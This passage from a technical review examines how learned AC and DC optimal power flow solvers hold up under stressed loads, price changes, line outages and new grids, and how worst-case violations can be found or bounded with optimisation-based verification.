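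Recovery can also fail. On the 300-bus grid with no shift, the conventional solver found no answer in 108 of 1,000 test cases. The method then returned the original prediction, which had already failed the check, so an operator would need an alarm in such cases. Liu and colleagues did not test shifts on the 300-bus grid, so it is unclear whether recovery would fail more often there under heavy load.

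### Stressed conditions in STORM-OPF

STORM-OPF, a 2026 benchmark, tests learned AC solvers under stressed conditions. This account is based on a later paper by the same team, Afrin and Ardakanian, who reused the benchmark's scenarios and measures on a 14-bus grid. They trained three solvers on ordinary loads and tested them on 1,000 cases from each of five scenarios. In the ordinary scenario, each load varies independently by up to 10%. The other four represent extreme weather, light load, a shift of load from one part of the grid to another, and heavy load.

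The solvers use physics differently. DeepOPF predicts some of the quantities and calculates the rest from the network equations. The second solver, a physics-informed neural network, has the equations and the conditions for an optimal dispatch built into its training. FSNet predicts the voltages and then runs a procedure to reduce violations before it returns a dispatch. The feasibility rates without any further correction were:

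| Scenario | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loads | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Geographic shift | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

The conventional solver found a feasible dispatch in all 5,000 cases, so the failures can't be due to cases that had no feasible dispatch. The three solvers perform almost identically on ordinary loads, but their average rates over the four stressed scenarios are 33%, 2% and 99%.

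DeepOPF passed most of the heavy-load cases and none of the light-load ones, so a tester who treated peak demand as the worst case would have missed its greater weakness. This may be because lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power, which raises voltages and can push generators to the lower end of their reactive range. Afrin and Ardakanian don't report which limits the dispatches violated, so this explanation is a guess.

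The results don't include the size of the violations either. Because the tolerances are tight, a feasibility rate of 0% could reflect either small violations or dangerous ones. The 14-bus grid is also much smaller than the grids operators run.

FSNet's results suggest that work done after the first prediction matters more than physics built into training, which agrees with the heavy-load results from the 118-bus grid. With this extra work, FSNet took about 64 milliseconds per case, roughly twice as long as the other two but less than a third of the conventional solver's time. Its dispatches cost 10% more on average than the cheapest found by repeated runs of the conventional solver.

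STORM-OPF tested adding stressed cases to the training data, and according to Afrin and Ardakanian this did not consistently restore feasibility. A vendor who has retrained a solver this way may well have improved it, but the tester has to measure any improvement.

In Liu and colleagues' AC tests on the 118-bus grid, adding ordinary training data reduced violations more slowly than prediction errors. Based on their fitted curves, doubling the training data would reduce the ordinary neural network's prediction error by about 32% but its reactive power violations by only about 10%. The reactive power curve fits the data loosely, and both figures apply to unshifted loads.

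### Shifted loads and solar output on distribution grids

*Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems*, by a team from MIT and GE Vernova, tests a learned solver on three distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to customers. A neural network sets the output of 50 to 100 solar units per grid. Its inputs are the loads, the available solar power, the switch positions, and the weights the operator gives to different objectives. The method then clips each setpoint to what the unit can deliver and runs a power flow calculation.

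Voltage and line limits are soft in this problem. A dispatch that breaks one remains allowed, but its objective value gets worse:

$$
F = \text{weighted cost} + \text{weighted unused solar power} + \text{penalties for broken limits}
$$

Each gap in the results is the difference between *F* and the value a conventional solver reaches, as a percentage of the conventional solver's value. These gaps are therefore not the cost gaps used so far, and they can't be converted into feasibility rates. On the 240-bus grid, even the conventional solver's dispatches incurred a penalty in 88% of ordinary test cases.

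To create a shift, the team multiplied every load and every unit's available solar power by its own random factor:

$$
1\pm(\delta+\delta|Z|)
$$

*Z* is a standard normal random number, and the sign is random too. At δ = 0.2, every input changes by at least 20%, and by 36% on average. The mean gaps were:

| Grid | No shift | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 buses | 0.32% | 0.25% | 5.65% | 9.50% |
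| 240 buses | 0.92% | 0.76% | 0.56% | 0.49% |
| 906 buses | 0.56% | 0.64% | 8.27% | 15.80% |

The smallest shift made almost no difference. Under the largest, the mean gaps on the 123- and 906-bus grids are high, but the medians are only 0.21% and 0.06%. On the 906-bus grid, 87% of cases stayed within a 1% gap, so the other 13% must have averaged at least 115% for the mean to reach 15.8%. On the 123-bus grid, the worst 26% of cases must have averaged at least about 34%. Because the shortfall is almost entirely voltage penalties, as noted earlier, the safety problem is concentrated in these cases.

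On the 240-bus grid, the relative gap between the learned and conventional solvers shrank as the shift grew because the gap is divided by the conventional solver's objective value, which roughly doubled as its voltage penalties increased. The absolute difference between the two solvers hardly changed, so the smaller gap does not show that the learned solver improved.

The team also reports small gaps for high load with little solar power and for low load with plenty of it. But 40% of the training data came from these same two ranges, so the results don't show how the solver handles a shift. For real shifts, the team suggests adding shifted samples to the training data, which would take little extra work because this method needs no solved cases. This may work for this solver, but the team didn't test it, and the STORM-OPF finding is a reason not to assume it will.

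### Why a moderate shift can be harmless or ruinous

The percentage change in load is a poor predictor of the harm it causes. In the three-bus network, where the correct dispatch bends at 150 MW, raising the load from 140 MW by 6% does no harm, but raising it by 11% makes the learned dispatch unsafe. A grid operating near such a bend can fail under a shift that would be harmless in another grid.

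The range of loads in the training data also matters. The distribution-grid team trained on loads from 20% to 150% of their base values, so many shifted cases still resembled training cases. Afrin and Ardakanian's solvers were trained on loads near their ordinary values, and most of their stressed scenarios probably lay well outside that range. The tests also differ in whether loads change independently or in the same direction, as they do under heavy load and in extreme weather.

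The 906-bus result also looks different depending on the measure. The median gap is 0.06%, but the mean gap is 15.8%. A strict feasibility rate would give a third impression.

For each shifted test set, it would help to report how far total demand moved and what share of the cases have a combination of binding limits that never occurred in training. The second figure, which is already in the reference solver's output, would show whether a solver passed because it handles new situations or because the test contained hardly any.

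### Price changes

The size of a price change can also be a poor guide to its effect on the cheapest dispatch. In the three-bus network, raising generator 1's price from $20 to $39 does not change the cheapest dispatch, but raising it another $2 causes the jump described earlier. Doubling both generators' prices does not change the dispatch. A price test therefore has to change generators' prices relative to one another, because raising only the general price level may leave the dispatch unchanged.

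*SafePowerGraph* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tests graph neural networks on power flow and OPF. Its benchmark covers five grids with 9 to 13,659 buses and includes in-distribution load variation, energy price changes and the outage of one line. A preprint of the same name (Ghamizi, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2024) explains the design. Each generator's cost has a fixed part, a part proportional to output and a part proportional to output squared. The price test changes only the part proportional to output and never switches a generator off completely.

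The preprint defines a robust model *h* as one that stays close to a conventional solver *g* for every allowed change δ to the inputs *X*, provided that *g* converges:

$$
\|h(X+\delta)-g(X+\delta)\|\le\mu
$$

Here μ is the largest acceptable error. Under this definition, the model receives the new prices as inputs, which makes it the riskier type of solver discussed earlier. A model's error can also stay within μ while its solution breaks a binding limit.

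Price changes were the hardest of the three variations. Ma and colleagues report that these changes increased the error in the slack bus's reactive power by up to five orders of magnitude compared with in-distribution conditions. That figure is the extreme for one quantity, and the ratio depends on how small the original error was. The preprint measures squared errors. If the ratio refers to those, the error itself grew by a factor of about 300, and whether that is dangerous depends on the starting value in Mvar.

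The direction of the result makes sense because a new price order can move production to a different part of the grid, which changes the flows and the reactive power that the lines consume. The slack bus has to cover the difference. A model trained on only one price order has no examples of these changes to learn from.

Graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbouring bus, consistently had the lowest prediction errors and constraint violation rates. The training loss also mattered. Ghamizi and colleagues combine the usual imitation error with separate penalties for violating the power flow equations and equipment limits and, in OPF, a term for generation cost. For line outages, Ma and colleagues found that including physics in the loss reduced the mismatch in the power flow equations by up to a factor of ten. A smaller mismatch makes the predicted grid state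 more physically plausible, but lines can still be overloaded in that state.

Popli and colleagues also found large prediction errors after a cost increase, though their network did not take prices as input. Neither result shows what share of dispatches would become unsafe after a price change. The load tests can't show this either, because most of the solvers in them don't take prices as input. The distribution-grid solver does take the weights for cost and unused solar power as input, but the shift test didn't change them.

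The evidence also covers a narrow set of equipment. Ghamizi and colleagues' grid model contains buses, lines, transformers, generators, loads and capacitors, but no storage. A battery's best output depends on prices in both the current and coming hours, so a wrong response to a price spike could leave it empty when the grid later needs it. Testing for this error would require a sequence of linked dispatches, but these benchmarks score each operating condition separately.

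If a solver takes prices as input, a tester can measure the missing feasibility rate with little extra work. The tester starts with cases that the solver passes, keeps the loads and network fixed, and changes the price of one fuel until the reference dispatch moves to a new set of binding limits. Power flow calculations on both sides of that point show whether the solver's dispatch remains safe. The test cases should include combinations such as expensive gas at peak load.

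## Test results under changed topology

A learned solver can respond correctly to an outage only if its inputs reflect the change. Some solvers receive no information about the network, some receive it as a graph, and some calculate with the network equations at every step. In published tests, graph-based solvers often keep the dispatch cost within a few percent of the optimum after a single outage absent from the training data, but a near-optimal cost does not show that the dispatch is safe. Predictions are far worse on an entirely new grid. A solver that repeats the steps of a conventional algorithm produces the smallest overloads, but those results apply only to the DC model.

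### What counts as an unseen topology

Papers use "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty. The easiest test combines new loads with outages that also occur in the training data. A harder one switches off equipment that was in service in every training case. The hardest uses a grid absent from the training data.

Drawing outages at random usually produces the easiest test. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Arowolo and Cremer (2025) trained some of their models on 270,000 cases with one random outage each. The 118-bus grid has 240 possible outages, so each appears more than 1,000 times on average, and a random test set contains no new ones. CANOS, a graph neural network solver from 2024, also used random outages. Its developers call it robust to N-1 changes, but most of its test outages had probably occurred in training.

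### Separate models and quick retraining

A solver that takes only loads as input needs a separate model for every topology. Covering the intact 118-bus grid and each single outage would require 241 models. With 10,000 training cases per model and 0.84 seconds to solve each case, generating the data would take about 23 days on one processor core. Covering every pair of outages as well would take almost eight years. Chen and colleagues retrain daily, which can prepare a model for planned outages but not for a line that trips unexpectedly during the day.

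Chen, Lakshminarayana, Maple and Poor proposed using meta-learning for dispatch in 2020. Their method trains on several topologies to find starting weights that adapt to a new topology with a little more training. The operator still has to solve some cases for the new topology and retrain the model before using it.

That delay can be short. Jolotia and Pareek retrained ordinary power flow surrogates, without meta-learning, for single line outages on a 300-bus grid. For each outage, 4,000 training steps took under four seconds. For the outage of the most heavily loaded line, retraining on 400 solved cases cut the average voltage error from 0.0027 to 0.0011 per unit. But each retraining produces a new, untested model, and a test of the starting weights doesn't cover it. The tester would have to approve the retraining procedure by running it on many outages and checking each resulting model.

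### How a graph neural network responds to an outage

A graph neural network can use one set of weights for many topologies because it applies the same small calculations at every bus and line:

1. Each bus starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as its load and its generator's price and limits.
2. For each line in service, a small neural network combines the numbers at both ends with the line's own data to form a message.
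3. Each bus adds up the messages from its lines, and another small network uses the total to update the bus's numbers.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, a final network converts the numbers at each generator into an output level.

In simplified form, one round at bus *i* is:

$$
h_i^{\text{new}}=h_i+U\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j\in N_i}M(h_i,h_j,e_{ij})\Big)
$$

Here *h* is a bus's list of numbers, *e* is the line's data, *M* and *U* are the small networks, and *N* with the index *i* is the set of buses with a working line to bus *i*. A line outage removes one term from the sum at each of the two buses the line connected.

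Removing the term changes the network's output, but not necessarily to the correct value. In the three-bus grid, losing line 1-2 removes one of the two messages that bus 1 receives. At a load of 140 MW, the limit on a different line then requires cutting generator 1 from 140 to 100 MW. If line 1-2 was in service in every training case, the sum at bus 1 always contained two messages, so the network was never trained to respond to a sum containing only one.

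Jolotia and Pareek trained surrogates on the intact 30-bus grid and then removed its two most heavily loaded lines. A graph neural network that received the new topology had an average error of 0.0157 per unit over all predicted quantities, compared with 0.0155 for an ordinary neural network that didn't receive it. In the Delft study, too, the graph surrogates did no better than the load-only ones after training on a single topology.

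A solver can also fail to account for a distant line that limits a generator's output. Each round carries information across one line, so after five rounds the values computed for a generator reflect only the part of the grid within five lines of it. According to Arowolo and Cremer, CANOS needs up to 60 rounds on large grids, so training it takes a lot of computation.

Arowolo and Cremer instead use five rounds and add an attention step, which lets every part of the grid exchange information directly with every other part. They also describe each bus by its electrical distance to all the others. On the intact 118-bus grid, this design had a cost gap of 0.10%, compared with 1.24% without the attention step and the distances. A simpler graph network with 14 rounds, enough for information to cross the whole grid, had a gap of 5.15%, so extra rounds alone did not solve the problem.

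### Dispatch after outages that never occurred in training

Arowolo and Cremer trained their AC dispatch solver only on intact grids and tested it on the same grids with one random line, transformer or generator out of service. The average cost gap stayed below 3% on cases from *OPFData* and *PGLearn*, but was 6.9% on 118-bus cases from gridfm-datakit, where generation costs also vary. The solver did better on a 500-bus grid than on the 118-bus one. Arowolo and Cremer suggest that difficulty depends more on how many limits bind than on grid size.

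They then added 100 outage cases to the 118-bus training data, choosing those with the most expensive dispatches, and the gap fell from 6.9% to 1.4%. This is a large gain from very little data, but the 1.4% gap no longer measures performance on unseen outages. High load or prices can also make a dispatch expensive, so some of the gain may come from adding stressed loads and prices to the training data rather than from the outages. Adding 100 equally expensive cases from the intact grid instead would show how much the outages contributed.

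The outage results are mainly cost gaps, which are a poor guide to safety. Violations were larger than for models trained on outages, but Arowolo and Cremer give no feasibility rate. Their results for the intact 118-bus grid show that large violations can occur even when the cost gap is small. The dispatches had a cost gap of 0.10%, but a power flow calculation showed that one exceeded a generator's active power limit by 1.06 per unit, or about 106 MW on the usual base. The largest reactive power violation was about 397 Mvar.

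The power flow check took 466 milliseconds per case, compared with 13 milliseconds for the neural network. Arowolo and Cremer cite a time of 421 milliseconds, from another study, for a conventional AC-OPF solver on the same grid. The comparison is therefore rough, but on this grid the neural network with the check seems to be no faster than the conventional solver.

### Entirely new grids

Moving to a new grid changes the number of buses, the generators, the limits and the typical flows at once. Arowolo and Cremer trained one solver on five intact grids with 14 to 500 buses and applied it to an intact 2,000-bus grid, where the cost gap was 57%. Further training on 5% of the usual amount of data for the large grid reduced the gap to 0.47%, compared with 1.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Training on the smaller grids was a useful starting point, but the solver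 was unusable until it was also trained on data from the new grid.

*LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares graph-based AC dispatch solvers on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses. Its "held-out topology" tests leave a whole grid out of training. The training and test cases vary the loads but include no outages. The paper compares an ordinary graph transformer, which uses attention between neighbouring buses, with a heterogeneous one, which has separate weights for buses, generators, loads and lines.

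The main measure is a violation score:

$$
\text{score}=\frac{\lVert\text{power imbalances}\rVert_2+\lVert\text{line overloads}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{N}}
$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, and *N* is the number of buses. Jin and colleagues average each norm over the test cases. The heterogeneous transformer appears twice in the results, once with a plain imitation loss and once with added penalties for imbalances and overloads:

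| Training grids | New grid | Ordinary transformer, imitation | Heterogeneous transformer, imitation | Heterogeneous transformer, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 118 | 9.12 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 57 and 118 | 30 | 4.85 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 and 118 | 57 | 1.99 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| 30 and 57 | 118 | 26.3 | 12.3 | 0.91 |

Penalties reduced the score in every test, by factors of 3 to 82. These models predict voltages and generator outputs together, so nearly every training prediction has some power imbalance for the penalty to correct. In the three-bus example, by contrast, a penalty for line overloads had no effect because no training case had an overload.

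A low score doesn't guarantee a good dispatch. With the 57-bus grid held out, penalties cut the score from 1.48 to 0.02, so the predictions came close to balancing power, but their error relative to the reference solution fell only from 5.6 to 5.2. The score of 0.91 on the 118-bus grid may also reflect a large imbalance. If it is in per unit on a 100 MW base and comes mainly from power balance, the typical imbalance is about 90 MW per bus.

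*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, by Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), tests whether changes in training improve power flow surrogates' performance on a new grid. The team trained three surrogates on the 30-, 57- and 118-bus grids, then measured their average power imbalance per bus on a 500-bus grid. Both the training and test data contained cases with up to two outages.

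| Change in training | Effect on the new 500-bus grid |
|---|---|
| Minimise power imbalance instead of imitating solved cases | Better for two surrogates, no gain for the one adapted from CANOS |
| Train on three small grids instead of one | About the same as training on the 118-bus grid alone |
| Vary the lines' electrical properties at random | Up to 54.6% less imbalance for the CANOS adaptation, no clear gain for the model that ignores line data |
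| Remove two more lines or generators from each training case | Inconsistent, and sometimes worse |

Training on outages may still help, despite the last result. The original data already contained up to two outages, and Rivera and colleagues found that training on single outages helped with double ones on the same grid. Sanghi and colleagues also didn't check whether the extra outages split the grid or left it without a solution, so some of the added cases may have been impossible.

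In tests on the new grid, the imbalance at the worst bus was up to 45 times the average. In one case, the average was 17 and the worst bus reached 775. These figures are presumably in per unit, so the worst imbalance would be 77,500 MW on a 100 MW base. The CANOS adaptation trained with varied line properties did much better, and its worst-bus imbalance was close to that of a model trained directly on the 500-bus grid.

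### Network equations inside the solver

Chehade and Zhu built Loop-OPF, which returns a dispatch, from the steps of a conventional algorithm. Every step uses the equations of the current network, so the solver does not have to learn how an outage changes the flows. The tests all use the DC model.

The algorithm, called the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, finds the dispatch by adjusting charges on imbalance and congestion. In the version that the tests use, one step is:

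$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda &\leftarrow \lambda+\sigma\left(\textstyle\sum p-\sum d\right)\\
\nu &\leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \nu+\sigma(Hp-g)\right)\\
p &\leftarrow \text{clip}\left[(I+\tau Q)^{-1}\left(p-\tau(q+\lambda\mathbf 1+H^{\top}\nu)\right)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The charge λ rises when generation *p* exceeds demand *d* and falls when generation is below demand. Each power line has two charges ν, one for each direction of flow, that rise while the line is overloaded. The matrix *H* and vector *g* contain the network equations and line limits. The last line of the update moves each generator's output towards a lower total of its own costs (*Q* and *q*) and the charges, and "clip" keeps that output within the generator's limits. Training adjusts only two numbers in each model, the step sizes σ and τ.

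An outage changes *H* and *g* or a generator's limits, but not the learned step sizes. On the three-bus grid with line 1-2 out and a load of 140 MW, the loop can converge only to the correct dispatch of 100 and 40 MW. The charge on line 1-3 is then $20 per megawatt, the difference between the generators' prices. Reaching this dispatch requires correct operator data. If the data still list line 1-2 as in service, the loop converges to 140 and 0 MW and overloads line 1-3 by 40%.

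Chehade and Zhu prove that the dispatch at which the loop comes to rest is feasible and optimal under these conditions:

- **Convexity.** The cost function is convex and the limits are linear, as in DC-OPF.
- **Regularity.** Generator limits are finite, and some dispatch meets demand with every line strictly below its limit. At a load of 180 MW on the intact three-bus grid, this fails because the only feasible dispatch fills both lines into the load bus.
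- **Convergence.** The steps settle at a fixed point. The proof assumes this, and it doesn't say how many steps are necessary.

If no feasible dispatch exists, the solver's loop cannot converge, but it still returns a dispatch when it reaches its step limit. A tester should therefore check whether the solver reports that it stopped before converging.

For the outage tests, Chehade and Zhu used 22 lines and 22 generators for training outages and a separate 7 lines and 7 generators for test outages. The test outages were therefore unseen, with one element out at a time on a familiar grid. About a quarter of the 2,000 test cases per grid had no outage. The two comparison models, a dense neural network and the graph neural network of Liu, Wu and Zhu, also received the new topology. The table gives the worst line overload in each case, averaged over all cases:

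| Grid | Loop-OPF | Dense network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | Under 0.001% | 9.9% | 6.2% |
| 1,354 buses | 1.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 2,869 buses, few congested lines | 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 9,241 buses | 0.35% | 2.5% | 17.6% |

Loop-OPF's average overload is at most 1.6%, compared with 2.5% to 17.6% for the other models on the three congested grids. Individual overloads could be much larger than these averages. If nine cases in ten had no overload, an average of 1.6% would mean the rest averaged 16%. The 17.6% may reflect poor training more than the outages, since that model's cost gap was 32%, which suggests that it never learned the 9,241-bus problem properly.

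Most of Loop-OPF's remaining overload on the 1,354-bus grid seems to come from stopping early. A version trained and tested without outages had almost the same average overload there, 1.4%. Both versions stopped after at most 600 steps. With 8,192 steps, the average worst overload in the outage tests fell below 0.21 MW on every grid. Training roughly halved the number of steps needed on the congested grids, but with only 64 steps the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the 1,354-bus grid.

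Each step takes 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds on the three smaller grids, so 600 steps take about a second and 8,192 take 13 to 16 seconds. Liu and colleagues' projection method took only 11 milliseconds on a 300-bus grid, though on different hardware. Chehade and Zhu don't compare Loop-OPF's running time with that of their conventional solver, so it is unclear whether Loop-OPF saves any time.

In a test of security-constrained OPF on the 300-bus grid with a list of 32 line outages, Loop-OPF met every limit to within 0.001 MW in all 2,000 test cases. Two other learned solvers did so in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. Training and testing used the same list of outages, so this test shows how well the solvers satisfy many limits at once, but not how well they adapt to new outages.

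The proof of optimality does not carry over to the AC problem. Chehade and Zhu say that the same steps could be used there and that any point where they settle would be stationary, meaning that it satisfies the limits and no small change improves the cost to first order. However, the steps might not settle, and even if they do, a much cheaper dispatch could exist. A dispatch that passes the DC tests still needs an AC power flow calculation.

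### Adjusting a surrogate without retraining

Jolotia and Pareek adapt a power flow surrogate to an outage by correcting its output. They first calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the correct results *y* on the intact grid. They then train the surrogate to predict a "whitened" version *z*, in which every quantity has mean zero and variance one and no two quantities are correlated. After an outage, they solve a few hundred power flows on the new topology and use the new mean and covariance, marked with a prime, to convert the prediction back:

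$$
z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(y-\mu),\qquad \hat y=(\Sigma')^{1/2}\hat z+\mu'
$$

The surrogate is tested without retraining, on the same grid it was trained on but with line outages that were absent from training. Some tests remove two lines at once. With the two busiest lines of the 30-bus grid out, the correction reduced an ordinary neural network's average error from 0.0155 to 0.00056 per unit. On the 118-bus grid, errors stayed close to their intact-grid level across all 166 single-line outages tested.

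Replacing only the mean accounts for 98% of the improvement in the 30-bus example, partly because the grid never moved far from its average state. Loads varied independently by up to 20%, while generator outputs and voltage settings stayed fixed. A surrogate that checks a learned solver has to handle a different dispatch in every case, and these tests don't show whether the correction would work as well under those conditions.

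The correction also needs about 400 solved power flows for each new outage. Jolotia and Pareek's timings imply that each takes about 17 milliseconds to compute on the 118-bus grid. An operator who needs to check only one dispatch after an outage could run one conventional power flow instead. The correction saves time only when the operator needs far more than 400 answers for the same topology, as in a study of many possible loads.

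The same correction may not work for dispatch, and Jolotia and Pareek don't claim that it does. Suppose the three-bus solver was trained on loads spread evenly from 100 to 140 MW, where generator 2 always produced nothing. Its whitened output for generator 2 is therefore always zero. With line 1-2 out, the correct dispatch holds generator 1 at 100 MW and raises generator 2 from 0 to 40 MW as load grows, so the new means are 100 and 20 MW. The corrected solver would return these means at every load, leaving the grid 20 MW short when the load is 140 MW.

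## Searching for the worst cases

A random test can easily miss a failure that occurs in only a small part of the operating range. If a learned solver is unsafe in 0.1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random cases include none of them. Failures that depend on several loads being extreme together are much harder to find. Suppose a line overloads only when ten particular loads are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If the loads are sampled independently and uniformly, only one case in ten billion meets that condition.

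A tester can treat loads as unknowns, rather than sampling them, and use an optimisation program to search for the values that cause the largest violation. Researchers call these test cases adversarial inputs. Some methods also produce a certificate, a proof that no input in a stated range causes a violation above a stated size.

### The search on the three-bus grid

For the three-bus solver that assigns the whole load to generator 1, the search for the largest flow on line 1-3 is:

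$$
\max_{D}\ \tfrac23 D\quad\text{subject to}\quad 100\le D\le 140
$$

The largest flow on the line is 93.3 MW, at a load of 140 MW. This maximum covers every load in the range, so it proves that the solver cannot overload the line within that range. Over a range of 100 to 165 MW, the largest flow is 110 MW, a 10% overload, and the load of 165 MW is a test case that demonstrates it.

This solver's rule is a single straight line, so the largest flow has to be at one end of the range. A neural network's output can bend many times. The bends usually come from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One such unit can give the three-bus solver the bend it needs:

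$$
r=\max(0,\,D-150),\qquad P_1=D-2r,\qquad P_2=2r
$$

This is the correct dispatch for every load from 100 to 180 MW. Suppose training puts the bend at 155 MW instead of 150. The flow on line 1-3 is then two-thirds of *D* − *r*, and the tester wants to find the maximum flow for loads from 100 to 165 MW.

To make this a problem that standard software can solve, the tester replaces each ReLU unit with linear constraints and a variable *b* that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a unit with input *a*, output *z*, and an input range from *L* (negative) to *U* (positive), the constraints are:

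$$
z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le U\,b,\qquad z\le a-L(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}
$$

If *b* is 0, the first and third constraints force *z* to zero. If *b* is 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *a*. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

In the example, *a* is *D* − 155, which ranges from −55 to 10. When the unit is off, the load is at most 155 MW, so the flow is at most 103.3 MW. When the unit is on, the flow stays at 103.3 MW whatever the load. The worst overload is therefore 3.3%.

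A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ on-off combinations, far too many to check one by one, so the program uses upper bounds to rule out large groups at once. A crude bound for the example ignores the link between *D* and *r*. *D* is at most 165 and *r* is at least 0, so the flow can't exceed 110 MW. This bound is valid but too pessimistic, because *r* is 10 when the load is 165 MW. It would prove the solver safe if the line's limit were 115 MW. It can't do so for a limit of 100 MW, so the program has to consider the on and off cases separately.

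If the program runs out of time, it can still report the worst case it has found and an upper bound. The true worst case lies between them.

### Worst violations of DC solvers

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate worst-case guarantees for learned DC-OPF solvers. They let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid they solved 100,000 sampled cases and trained five networks, each with three layers of 50 ReLU units. They then compared the largest violation in the samples, including the training cases, with the largest one that the optimiser found. The results, in MW, are averages over the five networks:

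| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, samples | Line limits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
| 57 buses | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 buses | 228 | 1,563 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 buses | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

In 100,000 samples on the 118-bus grid, no line was overloaded by more than 16 MW, but the worst case was 511 MW. On the 57-bus grid, the search proved that no load in the range could overload a line. On a laptop, tightening the bounds on the units' inputs took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst violations took another 1.4 minutes.

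The worst violations were often at or near the slack generator. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of 35 networks, and the worst overload was on a line directly connected to its bus in 24 of 35. A tester who can't run a full search could therefore start with the lines around that bus.

The worst loads were at the edge of the permitted range. On three grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end reduced every worst-case figure by more than 80%. Venzke and colleagues therefore suggest training a solver on a wider range of loads than it will face in use.

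To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed a unit as permanently on or off if it had never switched in the dataset, which eliminated the on-off variable for more than half of the units. This weakens the guarantees because such a unit could still switch at a load that nobody sampled, so the true worst case may be larger than the published one. For a strict proof, a tester can fix a unit only if the bounds on its input show that it can't switch.

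Checking each limit in a separate run can take a long time on a large grid. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) shows how to express all possible violations as extra ReLU layers, so one run finds the largest.

### How far a dispatch can be from the cheapest

The worst cost gap is harder to find than the worst overload, because finding the cheapest dispatch for each load is an optimisation problem of its own. Venzke and colleagues added the mathematical conditions for an optimal dispatch to their program. It then took about 26 minutes to solve the 118-bus grid and had not solved the two larger grids after three hours.

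Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, use a simpler formulation:

$$
\max_{d,\,p}\ C(\hat p(d))-C(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\ \text{is feasible for load}\ d
$$

Here *p* with a hat is the learned dispatch and *p* is any feasible dispatch for the same load. Maximizing the difference selects the cheapest *p*, so the program doesn't need the optimality conditions.

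The worst case can lie inside the load range rather than at its ends. Suppose generator 1's price on the three-bus grid rises to $50 and the solver, which doesn't receive prices, still assigns that generator the whole load. The excess cost is $1,000 an hour at both 100 and 140 MW, but it peaks at $1,200 an hour at 120 MW, where line 2-3 reaches its limit in the cheapest dispatch. A tester who checked only the ends of the range would miss this maximum.

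Chen and colleagues tested solvers that keep every generator within its limits and match total generation to demand, but can overload lines for a penalty. The reported gaps include these penalties. All loads could rise or fall together by a stated percentage, and each could also vary by 5% on its own. Besides the exact method, they ran a gradient search, which starts from a sample load and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the gap.

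| Grid and common load change | Gradient search: largest gap found | Exact method: largest gap found | Exact method: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses, ±1% | $562,000 in 7 seconds | $564,000 in 3 minutes | Same, so proved |
| 300 buses, ±5% | $572,000 in 49 seconds | $651,000 in 2.9 hours | Same, so proved |
| 300 buses, ±20% | $572,000 in 18 seconds | $583,000 in 6 hours | $9.3 million |
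| 1,354 buses, ±20% | $571,000 in 76 seconds | $360,000 in 6 hours | $236 million |

The gradient search came within 0.4% of the proved worst case for the narrowest range in the table, but missed it by 12% when loads could change by 5%. On the largest grid, in just over a minute, it found a worse case than the exact method found in six hours. The times don't include solving the 50,000 sample cases that the search used to estimate the lowest cost.

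Unfinished searches can understate the worst gap. On the 300-bus grid, six hours of computing over the ±20% range found a gap of only $583,000, even though that range contains the whole ±5% range, where another search found a gap of $651,000. Testers should therefore include the bad cases from narrower searches in wider ones. The search on the 1,354-bus grid also did not finish, and its upper bound is about 400 times the largest gap found, which is too loose to help with a deployment decision.

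### Bounds for AC solvers

The AC equations multiply voltages together, so the search remains nonlinear even after on-off variables have removed the neural network's nonlinearity. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier study that could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. They studied power flow surrogates instead, on grids with 14 to 200 buses. Their method replaces the exact problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, then adds constraints step by step to remove solutions that the exact problem excludes. Its upper bounds on the surrogates' errors were often far tighter than those from a leading commercial solver.

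The largest AC-OPF grid in these studies has 793 buses. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* used bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network to obtain limits on the network's output. This method is fast enough to run during training, so the training loss could penalise the worst-case bound as well as violations in the training examples. After training, a slower program tightened the bounds by dividing the problem into subproblems, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds.

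The next table shows the largest violation of a generator's active power limit for neural networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Violations are in MW, assuming the usual 100 MW base.

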